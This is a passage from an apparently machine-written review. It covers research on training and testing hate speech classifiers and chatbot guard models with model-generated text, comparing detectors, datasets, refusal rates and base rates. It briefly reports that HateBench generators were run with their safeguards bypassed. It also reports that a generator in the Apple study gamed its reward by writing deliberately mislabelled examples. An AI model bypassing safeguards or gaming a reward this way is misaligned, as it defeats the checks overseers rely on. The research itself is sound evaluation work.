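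Overuse of one insult doesn't explain the scores any better. In Qwen3 32B's data, the most common insult makes up 56% of the uses of the top five insults, compared with 42% in the human data and 41% in Llama 3 8B's. Classifiers trained on Qwen3 32B's data still scored higher than those trained on Llama 3 8B's, whichever source sentences the data was generated from.

Much of the SST-2 loss comes from changed meaning. The score for keeping the meaning fell from 0.634 to between 0.472 and 0.559. Pletenev and colleagues think adding abuse to an already negative review often changes what it says, so BART learned from mismatched sentence pairs. Film reviews are also a poor match for the test sentences, which came from ParaDetox.

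On the ParaDetox sets, BART kept the meaning about as well when trained on generated data as when trained on human data. Its combined score was only 0.02 to 0.05 lower, mainly because more of its output was still toxic. A limited range of insults may explain some of this smaller gap. Excluding ties, GPT-4.1 preferred the model trained on human data in 51% to 62% of side-by-side comparisons.

These models rewrite text rather than classify it. A rewriting model has to find and remove every insult, but a classifier needs only one sign of hostility, and its pretraining may have taught it insults that are missing from the training set. However, a classifier may rely on a word that the generator overuses, and so flag friendly swearing and miss abuse phrased differently. ChatGPT overused an insulting adjective in its edits, which created this risk. Sen and colleagues didn't test how much the classifier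 depended on the adjective by removing it and retraining.

### Passing as human

Three teams asked people whether a person or a model had written a text. Their results differ widely.

| Study | Generator | Judges | Machine texts taken for human | Human posts taken for human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hartvigsen and colleagues | GPT-3 | Crowd workers | 90.5% | Not reported |
| Zhang and colleagues | Eight models | Three annotators per text | 59.0% | 77.5% |
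| Casula and colleagues | Three models, paraphrasing | Two specialists | About 10% | About 83% |

For 90.5% of 792 ToxiGen test statements, most of the three raters thought a human had written them. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that toxic statements were taken for human writing slightly more often than harmless ones, 92.9% against 90.2%. But all the statements were machine-written, so raters who always answered "human" would have produced a score of 100%. The result therefore doesn't show whether the raters could tell machine writing from human writing.

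Zhang and colleagues mixed PersonaHate texts with real HateXplain posts. Annotators identified the source correctly 59.2% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. They also rated how natural the texts sounded on a five-point scale, giving PersonaHate an average of 4.06 and the real posts 4.47.

Newer generators were no better than GPT-3 at passing as human, but the tests differed too much to rank the models. The specialists in Casula and colleagues' study were probably harder to fool than crowd workers. Longer texts also give a reader more chances to notice something odd. ToxiGen statements average about 90 characters, while the median PersonaHate text has more than 400.

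### Why realistic text can still be unrepresentative

A judge reads one text at a time, so a high pass rate shows only that each text is believable by itself. A thousand copies of one real post would all pass but be nearly useless for training. A training set also has to contain the different kinds of hate that people post, in roughly realistic proportions, or the classifier will train on few examples of some of them.

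ToxiGen is an extreme case. Hartvigsen and colleagues used a word list to count the texts without profanity or slurs in their dataset and in several human-written ones.

| Dataset | Written by | Texts without profanity or slurs |
|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | GPT-3 | 98.2% |
| Implicit Hate Corpus | People | 96.8% |
| DynaHate | People | 83.3% |
| Social Bias Frames | People | 71.5% |
| Davidson | People | 30.2% |
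| Founta | People | 26.1% |

The share of open abuse also varies a lot among human datasets because their creators searched for different things, so no single share is the right one. Hartvigsen and colleagues deliberately kept it low in ToxiGen because they wanted implicit hate. A classifier trained only on ToxiGen will therefore get almost no examples of open abuse, even if every statement sounds human.

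Researchers who generate hate speech also choose how many texts target each group. ToxiGen has about 10,000 toxic and 10,000 harmless statements for each of its 13 groups. In the PersonaHate training set, the largest group has 1.17 times as many texts as the smallest, while in the human-written HateXplain the ratio is 894 to 1. This balance helps keep a classifier from treating a group's name as a sign of hate, but the classifier learns nothing about how often each group is attacked, and its cut-off may need adjusting before use on a real platform.

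Context is harder to imitate. People post replies, in-jokes and comments on the day's news, while PersonaHate texts are short monologues that make sense on their own. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that social context and the habits of particular platforms are hard to reproduce in generated text, and they don't present PersonaHate as a replacement for human test sets.

PersonaHate is more varied than HateBenchSet, an earlier machine-generated dataset. When the texts were converted into numerical vectors, the average distance between hateful texts about the same group was 0.580 for PersonaHate and 0.512 for HateBenchSet. PersonaHate was more varied for 32 of the 34 groups, all except women and atheists. The PersonaHate paper doesn't report the same measurement for HateXplain or any other collection of human posts. The result therefore shows that adding speaker descriptions gives more variety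 than fixed prompts, but not how close that comes to the variety of real posts.

### Which models refuse

A generated dataset lacks anything its generators refused to write. Each of the eight PersonaHate generators received the same 155,380 requests, half for positive opinions about a group and half for negative ones. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Generator | Requests answered | Hateful share of answers | Hateful texts per 1,000 requests |
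|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 12.3% | 4.3% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.1% | 3.9% | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 70.5% | 3.6% | 25 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 71.4% | 15.2% | 109 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.1% | 17.5% | 117 |
| Mistral | 78.9% | 15.1% | 119 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.7% | 15.3% | 137 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.2% | 18.7% | 186 |

Llama 3.1 8B produced about 35 times as many hateful texts per request as Claude 3 Haiku. Refusals account for only part of this difference. GPT-4o mini answered as often as DeepSeek's model, but its answers were hateful less than a quarter as often, so it mostly wrote milder text. The three commercial generators were also among the six judges that labelled the texts. If a model tends to label its own writing as not hateful, its measured hate rate could be a little too low.

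The commercial models wrote so little of PersonaHate's hateful text that a classifier trained on the dataset learns to recognize hate speech mainly from the output of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the generation step of the HateBench study and added three newer models. In both studies, each model received 1,836 requests, and the table shows how many hateful texts resulted.

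| Generator | Original HateBench | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 312 | 0 |
| Vicuna 7B | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly 2 7B | 551 | 857 |
| OPT 6.7B | 310 | 742 |
| Mistral 7B | Not included | 1,253 |
| GPT-5 nano | Not included | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | Not included | 0 |

The counts of hateful texts from the older open models went up even though Becker and colleagues used the same versions. One likely reason is that people labelled the original texts, while GPT-5 mini labelled the new ones. When Becker and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini on the original dataset, it labelled 748 harmless texts hateful and 270 hateful texts harmless, so it probably inflates the totals. Its labels differed from people's most often on OPT's texts, and OPT's count more than doubled.

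The zeros are more reliable. Becker and colleagues checked 100 texts from each generator by hand and agreed with every label for GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss. For GPT-4, they disagreed only about whether some texts were harmless answers or refusals. The same models might respond differently to requests that weren't in this study.

A team that wants hateful training text is therefore likely to end up with older or smaller open models. Not every open model works, since gpt-oss wrote nothing hateful. Open models stay the same, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time. GPT-3.5 produced less than half as much hateful text in the replication, so a team that rebuilt the 2025 dataset through OpenAI's service would get a different one.

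Older models also write differently from newer ones. Zhang and colleagues describe GPT-4's texts in the original HateBenchSet as coherent but formulaic, and say that OPT more often produced fragments, such as unfinished sentences and forum-style replies. Smaller models may also be worse at writing subtle hate, as Llama 3 8B was when asked to rewrite open abuse as implicit hate.

Some models refuse to write hate speech more often than others, which can also teach a classifier a misleading shortcut. In the replication, GPT-4, GPT-5 nano and gpt-oss wrote 1,330 of the 5,899 harmless texts and none of the hateful ones. A classifier trained on that data could learn that anything in the style of those three models is harmless. It could then miss hateful human posts that are fluent and carefully worded. PersonaHate has a weaker version of the same imbalance.

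Refusals in the data cause a related problem. Zhang and colleagues removed refusals by searching for typical phrases, then used a second check to find and remove less obvious ones, which made up another 8.6% of outputs overall and 14% of Claude's. Any that remain would probably be labeled harmless, so a classifier could learn that a disclaimer means a text is safe. In Llama 2's paraphrases, disclaimers kept the hateful label of the original post, which would teach a classifier the opposite.

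Developers could remove the link between generator and label by taking equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts from each model and leaving out any model that writes only one kind. Zhang and colleagues balanced their training set by target group but not by generator, and they didn't test whether balancing the labels within each model would improve a classifier.

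## Detectors trained on human text and tested on generated text

Most detectors in everyday use were trained on human posts, so running them on generated text reverses the usual test. In the two studies that compared their performance on both kinds of text, they did better on generated text, even though their training should give them an advantage on human posts. Much generated text therefore seems easier to classify than what people write.

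### How HateBenchSet was made

For *HateBench*, researchers asked six models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna, Baichuan2, Dolly2 and OPT) for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 groups. They ran each model both in its normal state and with its safeguards bypassed. Removing 3,178 refusals from the 11,016 outputs left 7,838 texts, of which 3,641 were hateful. About 91% of the hateful texts came from the runs with safeguards bypassed.

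Two of the researchers labelled each text, and a third settled disagreements. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was above 0.9 for texts from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Baichuan2, but only 0.71 for Dolly2 and 0.61 for OPT, whose texts were often harder to interpret.

The researchers then ran eight detectors on the texts. They chose popular ones whose definitions of hate speech resembled their own. Two are commercial services, Google's Perspective and OpenAI Moderation, whose training data is not public. The other six were trained on human-written text. Among these, HSBERT is a BERT model trained on tweets, BERT-HateXplain was trained on HateXplain, and Cardiff-RoBERTa is listed in the study as TweetHate. For comparison, the researchers also ran all eight on the human-written MHS posts. The table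 shows macro-F1.

| Detector | All generated texts | GPT-3.5 | Vicuna | GPT-4 | OPT | MHS (human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.864 | 0.840 | 0.949 | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.742 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.852 | 0.905 | 0.909 | 0.658 | 0.726 | 0.632 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 0.825 | 0.844 | 0.892 | 0.710 | 0.687 | 0.660 |
| Perspective | 0.821 | 0.878 | 0.885 | 0.621 | 0.715 | 0.679 |
| HSBERT | 0.785 | 0.813 | 0.880 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.548 |
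| Detoxify (BERT) | 0.782 | 0.782 | 0.835 | 0.598 | 0.741 | 0.595 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.755 | 0.773 | 0.828 | 0.613 | 0.653 | 0.558 |
| Detoxify (RoBERTa) | 0.730 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.584 | 0.706 | 0.543 |

Every detector scored 12 to 24 points lower on MHS than on the generated texts as a whole. Cardiff-RoBERTa's score dropped the least, perhaps because its training data included some MHS tweets.

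The scores also depended heavily on the generator. The detectors averaged 0.87 on Vicuna's texts, 0.82 on GPT-3.5's, 0.70 on OPT's and 0.65 on GPT-4's.

### The 2026 replication

Becker and colleagues ran the same detectors, plus a newer version of OpenAI Moderation, on the same 7,838 texts, and their overall results were close to the original ones. LFTW-RoBERTa's precision and recall matched the original values to three decimal places, but its F1 was 0.818 instead of 0.825 because the replication's scores are F1 for the hateful class, while the original ones are macro-F1.

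F1 for the hateful class depends more on the base rate, which varies a lot between generators. The next table therefore includes the score of a program that flags every text as hateful. The last column gives the range across the detectors in the replication.

| Source of the texts | Hateful share | F1 of flagging everything | Detectors' F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 0.84 | 0.81 to 0.94 |
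| Vicuna | 62% | 0.76 | 0.89 to 0.95 |
| Baichuan2 | 45% | 0.62 | 0.67 to 0.78 |
| Dolly2 | 36% | 0.53 | 0.57 to 0.80 |
| GPT-4 | 31% | 0.47 | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| OPT | 27% | 0.43 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| MHS (human) | about 26% | 0.41 | 0.47 to 0.66 |

The GPT-4 share uses the original study's count of 321 hateful texts, which the replication's comparison table gives as 312, apparently by mistake.

Most detectors scored about 0.9 on GPT-3.5's texts, but flagging every text would score 0.84. BERT-HateXplain scored lower than that, at 0.81. The Baichuan2 column may contain an error, because its scores are well below the original ones although the overall scores on the same texts barely changed.

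### Why GPT-4's texts scored lower

In the HateBenchSet paper's figures, Perspective did worse on GPT-4's texts than on GPT-3.5's because it flagged more harmless texts. It correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Calculated from its F1 scores, it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's. The paper instead concludes that detectors struggle with hate speech from newer models.

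The researchers found profanity in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts and 17% of GPT-3.5's, including texts that enthusiastically praise a group in crude language. Some of their instructions asked for profanity, so part of the difference may reflect how GPT-4 followed those instructions rather than how it normally writes.

The GPT-4 collection has a smaller share of hateful texts than the GPT-3.5 collection, which explains a little under half of the fall in Perspective's F1 for the hateful class. If only that share had changed and Perspective's error rates had stayed the same, its F1 would have fallen from 0.93 to about 0.80. It fell to 0.61 in the replication, and extra false alarms explain the rest of the drop.

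Age doesn't explain the differences between generators either. OPT, released in May 2022, is the oldest of the six models, and its texts were almost as hard for detectors as GPT-4's. OPT's training data included Reddit posts, which may make its output more like human posts, but the low agreement between annotators suggests that some of its texts were unclear.

Becker and colleagues also write that detectors do worse on text from newer models such as GPT-5. Their data can't show this for hate speech, because GPT-5 nano wrote no hateful texts in the replication, so the only errors a detector could make on its output were false alarms.

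### How much of the drop on human posts is real

The eight detectors with MHS scores in the replication averaged 0.81 on HateBenchSet and 0.56 on MHS. Part of this drop comes from the difference in base rates, since 46% of HateBenchSet is hateful and only about 26% of MHS is.

Each detector's precision and recall on HateBenchSet can be used to calculate the F1 it would have on a collection that is 26% hateful, assuming its error rates stayed the same. Perspective, for example, caught 87% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 23% of the harmless ones. If 26% of the texts were hateful, its precision would fall from 0.77 to 0.58 and its F1 from 0.82 to 0.69. Its actual F1 on MHS was 0.48.

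| Detector | HateBenchSet | Same error rates, 26% hateful | MHS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| OpenAI Moderation, new version | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Detoxify (RoBERTa) | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Detoxify (BERT) | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| HSBERT | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

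On average, the base rate explains about half of the fall. It explains more than two thirds for HSBERT and the two Detoxify models, but only about a third for Perspective and OpenAI Moderation.

These figures assume that 26% of MHS is hateful, the share based on the annotators' answers to the hate speech question. Antypas and Camacho-Collados split the continuous severity score instead, and 33% of the tweets they took from MHS were labeled hateful. At 33%, the base rate would explain only about 7 of the 25 points.

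The detectors' cut-offs probably explain some of the remaining fall. Becker and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave each detector its highest F1 on HateBenchSet, and apparently kept it for MHS. The HateBenchSet scores are therefore the highest that any cut-off could give, but the MHS scores may not be. When hate is rarer, a higher cut-off is usually better. For Perspective and the new OpenAI Moderation, F1 dropped quickly on either side of the best cut-off, and these two detectors also have the largest unexplained falls. For Detoxify, the choice of cut-off made little difference. Tuning each detector's cut-off on a sample of MHS posts would have shown how much of the fall was due to the cut-offs.

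Some of the errors on MHS also reflect disagreement about where hate begins, because turning a severity scale into two classes splits posts that annotators found borderline between them. The smaller version of MHS that Casula and Tonelli used lacks about 4,300 comments, probably because annotators' answers averaged out at exactly "unclear", but the original *HateBench* comparison included them. HateBenchSet probably has fewer borderline texts, because the researchers asked for statements that were clearly for or against a group, and its annotators usually agreed.

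A comparison with HateXplain avoids most of the base-rate problem, because about 43% of the posts in the version that Zhang and colleagues used are hateful, close to HateBenchSet's 46%. All four detectors they tested still had lower F1 scores on the human posts.

| Detector | HateBenchSet | HateXplain | Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 85.3 | 79.9 | 75.8 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 82.7 | 71.7 | 90.8 |
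| LFTW-RoBERTa | 79.4 | 72.4 | 82.3 |
| Detoxify | 75.4 | 63.5 | 73.6 |

The gap of 5 to 12 points on HateXplain is better evidence than the raw fall on MHS that human posts can be harder to classify, though unreliable HateXplain labels may explain part of the gap. Cardiff-RoBERTa lost 11 points even though it had been trained on HateXplain tweets. But human posts aren't always harder. LFTW-RoBERTa did better on the Davidson tweets than on HateBenchSet, despite the tweets' lower base rate and without having been trained on them. Those tweets all contain a listed hate term, which is a much better sign of hate once the tweets labelled offensive are removed.

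### What a generated test can't predict

A high score on generated text doesn't show how well a detector will do on human posts, or even which detector will do best on them. In the original *HateBench* results, the eight detectors ranked fairly similarly on generated texts and MHS posts. But in the replication, Perspective ranked third on HateBenchSet and seventh of eight on MHS, and the new OpenAI Moderation ranked second and sixth. Of Llama Guard 3's four scores, the highest was on HateBenchSet and the lowest on MHS.

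The ranking of groups by score can also reverse between human and generated text. On human posts, Perspective's F1 was 0.80 to 0.85 for texts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and 0.76 for texts about straight people. On generated texts, it was 0.67 to 0.75 for gay, lesbian and bisexual people, and 0.83 for straight people. A company that used the generated test to find its detector's weak spots would have worked on texts about gay, lesbian and bisexual people, although the detector did worse on human posts about straight people.

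The replication's group scores are less reliable. Becker and colleagues report that Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, 508 of them wrongly, and attribute the errors to their cut-offs. But the original researchers generated only 324 outputs per group, including refusals, so the count of 595 can't be right.

### Easy generators and hard ones

The differences between generators may matter for training. If detectors that learned from human posts already score about 0.9 on a generator's texts, those texts probably contain few kinds of hate that the detectors miss. A classifier trained on them would learn mostly from clear cases and could score well on similar texts without learning to handle harder human posts. The classifiers trained on PersonaHate fit this pattern, scoring up to 88.9 on HateBenchSet and much less on human posts. But neither the original team nor the replication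 team trained separate classifiers on texts from the easy and hard generators and compared them on human posts, so it remains a guess that easy texts make poor training data.

Text that is harder for detectors to classify isn't necessarily better for training. GPT-4's harmless texts could help a classifier distinguish swearing from hate, which would help it with rude but harmless posts. OPT's could help it handle messy writing, but could also expose it to doubtful labels.

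Changing a generator's instructions can make its text harder to classify. *SoftHateBench* (Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz, 2026) used a language model to express hostile positions through subtle arguments instead of open abuse, producing 4,745 texts about 28 groups. Dedicated detectors, general-purpose language models and guard models all did worse on these than on openly hostile versions of the same positions. A developer who wants harder training examples may therefore get further by changing the instructions than by switching to a newer model, especially since some newer models refuse to write hate speech.

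## Generated data in moderation systems and chatbot safety filters

Social media companies use toxicity classifiers on posts that people write, so a classifier trained on generated posts has to work on human ones. The same is true of guard models when they screen what users type, but they also screen chatbot replies. Those replies are machine-written, so generated training text resembles them. Any mismatch is between language models, but it can still be large, as the detectors' uneven scores across HateBench's generators showed.

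Guard models also cover topics besides hate speech, such as weapons, self-harm, sexual content and privacy. Their developers usually publish one score for all categories, so most guard model results are only indirect evidence about hate speech.

### Hate speech on an ordinary day

Most hate speech datasets start from keywords or topics, so they can't show how a classifier would do on ordinary posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead samples from all the tweets posted in 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million. It contains 20,000 randomly drawn tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three trained annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets hateful, offensive or neutral.

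On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful were 2.5 to 19 times as common. At a base rate of 0.7%, about 4% of what the detector in the earlier base-rate example flags would be hateful.

Tonneau and colleagues measured average precision, which summarises a classifier's precision across all possible cut-offs. Unlike AUC, average precision depends on the base rate, and it equals the base rate for a classifier that scores texts at random. The table shows the English results in percent.

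| Detector | Existing hate speech datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 58.9 | 95.1 | 10.1 |
| Best open-source classifier | 38.2 | 82.2 | 9.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt only | 38.8 | 88.5 | 4.6 |
| Aya 23 8B, prompt only | 36.1 | 87.4 | 3.5 |

Across all languages, countries and detectors, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on the existing datasets and 9.4% on random tweets. Part of this drop occurs because hateful posts are rarer in random tweets. Random scoring would get about 69% on HateCheck but 0.4% on the English tweets, so Perspective's 10.1% on those tweets is about 25 times better than chance. Still, the low figure reflects what moderators would face. In none of the twelve samples could the best detector exceed 50% on both precision and recall at the same cut-off.

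Rude posts caused many of the false alarms. Of the 50 tweets the best detector scored highest in each sample, nearly a third were offensive but not hateful. Others quoted hate speech to discuss it, or were replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation. PersonaHate's self-contained monologues probably include few texts like these.

The detectors did better where existing datasets covered the groups that people attacked. Across the twelve samples, detection performance correlated with how closely the targets in the datasets matched those in the tweets (0.76), but not significantly with the number of labelled posts available. Political groups were the most neglected target. Few datasets cover them, although their share of the hate reached 66% in the German sample.

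The correlation is fragile because it rests on only twelve samples, but it suggests that generated text might help a platform by covering targets beyond the usual ones. A team can generate text about any target it chooses, and another quarter of a million statements about the usual targets would probably do little. Tonneau and colleagues didn't compare classifiers by the origin of their training data, so their results don't show whether generated text would have narrowed the gap.

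To catch more than 80% of the hate with the best public detectors, people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets, which is 5.1 million English tweets a day. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of the hate in most samples. Platforms may do better with private classifiers that also use an account's history, but Tonneau and colleagues note that platforms rarely publish detailed accuracy figures. The individual scores are rough because the samples contain few hateful tweets, from 31 in Kenya to 430 in India.

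### OpenAI's early moderation system

OpenAI has published more than most companies about how generated data affected a working filter. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service. The classifier had to work on production traffic, meaning the text that customers sent to the company's models and the text the models returned. In a random sample of this traffic, 0.17% of the texts were hateful.

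Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write the first examples for categories that public datasets barely covered, such as self-harm. Later, they had GPT-3 imitate the few real examples they had found of some rare subcategories, and people labelled the results. An early version of their classifier rated a mere mention of Black women as hateful. To correct this, they made synthetic sentences from templates such as "X is selfish", labelling them hateful when X was a group and safe when X was an object.

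The table shows average precision on production traffic as the team added data. The second column adds 100,000 unlabelled production texts to the public data. Markov and colleagues trained this version to make its internal representations of public and production text hard to tell apart, a way to shrink the distance term in Ben-David's error bound.

| Category | 90,000 public texts | Public + unlabelled traffic | Public + 69,000 synthetic | Public + synthetic + 60,000 labelled production texts |
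|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.491 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Hate with threats | 0.393 | 0.643 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.281 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.453 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

Synthetic text raised the score for hate by 0.13, and a slightly smaller number of labelled production texts then raised it by another 0.29. Synthetic text barely changed the score for self-harm and lowered the score for graphic violence. In three of the four categories, unlabelled real traffic helped more than labelled synthetic text.

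The labelled production texts had an advantage because they came from the same traffic as the test. The test set also can't be a simple random sample, because at a base rate of 0.17% only about nine of its roughly 5,500 texts would have been hateful. The 0.843 therefore doesn't measure the filter's precision on raw traffic.

Markov and colleagues' classifier got worse when they added a much larger amount of generated text, twice as many texts as they had labelled examples. They took the labels for the generated texts from the prompts, and they suspect that these noisy labels hurt because they already had plenty of good data. This fits the augmentation experiments, where generated text tended to help classifiers that started out weak.

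A company with its own traffic can also search it for rare examples instead of generating them. In each of three rounds, the team ran the current classifier on 500,000 production texts and sent about 2,000 to annotators, mainly those with high or uncertain scores. About 3% of the chosen texts were hateful, 18 times the share in a random sample.

### Where guard models get their training data

Most current guard models are language models fine-tuned to judge whether a message breaks a written policy, and much of their training text is machine-generated. For *ShieldGemma*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) at Google built a pool of 134,000 texts, 120,000 of them written by language models. They picked 15,000 varied and difficult texts, had three people label each, and trained on 10,500 of them. They also added copies in which a model had swapped one group's name for another's.

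Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, also used models for most of the labels. Their sources add up to about 75,400 model-written examples out of 86,759 in the training set, or 87%. GPT-4 checked the labels, and a comparison with human annotators on 500 examples found 92% agreement on whether a prompt was harmful but only 82% on whether a reply was. Rao and colleagues report that each source of data contributed to the result.

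The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes 1.19 million training examples, some human-labelled and some generated, but doesn't give the share of each. Several Qwen models voted on the labels. The team found that doubling the share of safe examples made the model pass borderline texts it had previously flagged. A team that generates its own training data chooses the share of safe examples, and so partly chooses how strict the filter will be.

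*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes Roblox Guard 1.0, which a team at the gaming platform Roblox trained on 384,233 examples. The team's own generators produced 173,831 of them, or 45%. Another 86,717 came from WildGuard's training data, which is itself mostly generated, so at least 65% of the examples are machine-generated.

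### Who wrote the test sets

Developers test guard models on benchmarks that also contain generated text. ToxicChat is the best check on human writing because it contains about 10,000 prompts that users typed into public chatbot demos. OpenAI's public moderation test set contains web text and some model-written text. WildGuard's test set contains 1,725 generated prompts with generated replies, all labelled by people. ShieldGemma's test set comes from the same largely generated pool as its training data.

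The table shows F1 for unsafe prompts. The Roblox row comes from Nandwana and colleagues and the others from the Qwen Team's report.

| Guard model | ToxicChat (real users) | OpenAI test set (mostly web text) | WildGuard test set (generated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 70.8 | 72.1 | 88.9 |
| Roblox Guard 8B | 79.1 | 70.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.9 | 68.8 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 82.8 | 81.3 | 85.6 |
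| ShieldGemma 9B | 69.4 | 82.1 | 54.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 53.8 | 79.5 | 76.4 |

WildGuard scores 17 to 18 points higher on generated prompts from its own pipeline than on the other two sets. Roblox Guard, which was trained on WildGuard's data, also scores at least 10 points higher on those prompts. Some of the difference may come from the three sets having different shares of unsafe text.

The two Qwen3Guard rows show the same model in two modes. Strict mode counts texts the model labels "controversial" as unsafe, and loose mode counts them as safe. Switching modes changes its ToxicChat score by 14 points, more than most differences between guard models in that column. The Qwen Team's headline average of 90.0 over seven prompt benchmarks uses the better mode for each benchmark. If either mode is used throughout, the average is about 86, which is about the same as WildGuard's 85.8 and slightly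 below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, another guard model.

Scores for the same guard model can also differ between reports. The Qwen Team gives ShieldGemma 9B an F1 of 54.2 on WildGuard's test prompts, while Nandwana and colleagues give 88.1 for a "ShieldGemma 7B", a size that Google's paper doesn't include. The two teams may have used different cut-offs or policies, but a gap of 34 points is large enough to matter when choosing a filter.

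ShieldGemma is the best case for generated text in this group, because people labelled everything it trained on. With the best cut-off for each test, the 9B model had an F1 of 0.828 on its own test prompts, 0.821 on OpenAI's web text and 0.694 on ToxicChat. The first Llama Guard, which trained on a similar number of examples, scored 0.758 and 0.616 on the last two. But the two models started from different language models, and Zeng and colleagues didn't train a version on human-written text, so ShieldGemma's lead may have nothing to do with how they made their data.

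### What happened when Roblox left out its generated data

Nandwana and colleagues trained a second version of their model without the examples they had generated. The table shows F1 scores on some of the tests.

| Test | With generated data | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox's own test | 79.6 | 20.3 | +59.3 |
| OpenAI test set | 70.3 | 49.2 | +21.1 |
| WildGuard, replies | 80.6 | 68.3 | +12.3 |
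| XSTest (prompts that look unsafe but aren't, mixed with unsafe ones) | 86.4 | 77.1 | +9.3 |
| WildGuard, prompts | 89.5 | 84.9 | +4.6 |
| ToxicChat | 79.1 | 74.8 | +4.3 |
| BeaverTails, replies | 87.3 | 85.3 | +2.0 |

Scores rose on nearly every test and fell on none. The largest gain was on Roblox's own test of 2,872 exchanges. People created these exchanges by trying to provoke bad replies, and policy experts labelled them. The test follows Roblox's rules, which also forbid things like sending users to other platforms or asking for donations, and public safety datasets have few examples of these violations. Roblox's generator had the policy document in its prompt and wrote examples for every rule.

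The gain therefore mostly reflects whether the training data covered Roblox's rules. The version without generated data did worse than flagging everything, which would get an F1 of about 47 on that test. Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5 and WildGuard 15.1, but GPT-4o, with only a prompt, reached 66.3. Only 85 of the 2,872 exchanges are hate speech, and Nandwana and colleagues don't report a separate score for them.

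This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of generated text either. More than a third of the "without" training set was still generated, because it included WildGuard's data. The full set also had 83% more examples, and the researchers didn't test whether adding the same number of labelled human messages would have helped more or less. The 4-point gain on ToxicChat is the best estimate here of how much the generated data helped with human-written prompts outside Roblox's rules.

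### Small filters and shifting cut-offs

Companies often want filters small enough to run on every message without a noticeable delay. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained a model of 300 million parameters on ToxicChat, WildGuard and a third safety dataset. They used it to find hard-to-classify examples, fine-tuned a larger model on those, and had the larger model write 10,000 new examples. The table shows the small model's scores before and after it trained on these.

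| Test | F1 before | F1 after | Average precision before | Average precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI test set | 0.595 | 0.615 | 0.704 | 0.751 |
| ToxicChat | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.737 | 0.783 |
| HarmBench | 0.839 | 0.874 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| WildGuard | 0.818 | 0.848 | 0.913 | 0.914 |

On ToxicChat, the generated data made the model better at ranking prompts but worse at classifying them. This happens when a model's scores shift and its old cut-off no longer fits. The HarmBench result also suggests a shift. HarmBench contains only unsafe prompts, so false alarms can't lower F1, and the rise in F1 means that recall went from about 72% to 78%. The model was probably flagging more prompts in general, as RoBERTa did after training on Mixtral's paraphrases. Choosing a new cut-off on a sample of real prompts might have turned the ToxicChat loss into a gain, but Ilin and colleagues don't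 report trying this.

They also tried rewarding the generator for text that the filter got wrong. The generator soon earned high rewards by writing unsafe text labeled "safe" and safe text labeled "unsafe". The researchers found this extreme form of label drift only by reading the output.

In *GRAID*, a study from the bank Capital One, Rad, Purpura and colleagues (2025) checked labels while generating data. A modified Llama 3.1 8B writes new versions of existing examples, using the label and a numerical summary of each one, so that the new texts cover the same range of meanings. Another model then rewrites examples more freely. A checking model rejects any rewrite that no longer fits its label, and a similarity measure rejects those too close to the original. The rewriting model then tries again with an explanation of what went wrong. The researchers report significant improvements for classifiers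 trained on the enlarged data. They tested on the same two datasets that supplied the training examples, WildGuard and BeaverTails, so the results don't show whether the gains extend to what people type elsewhere.

### Generator traces in an independent benchmark

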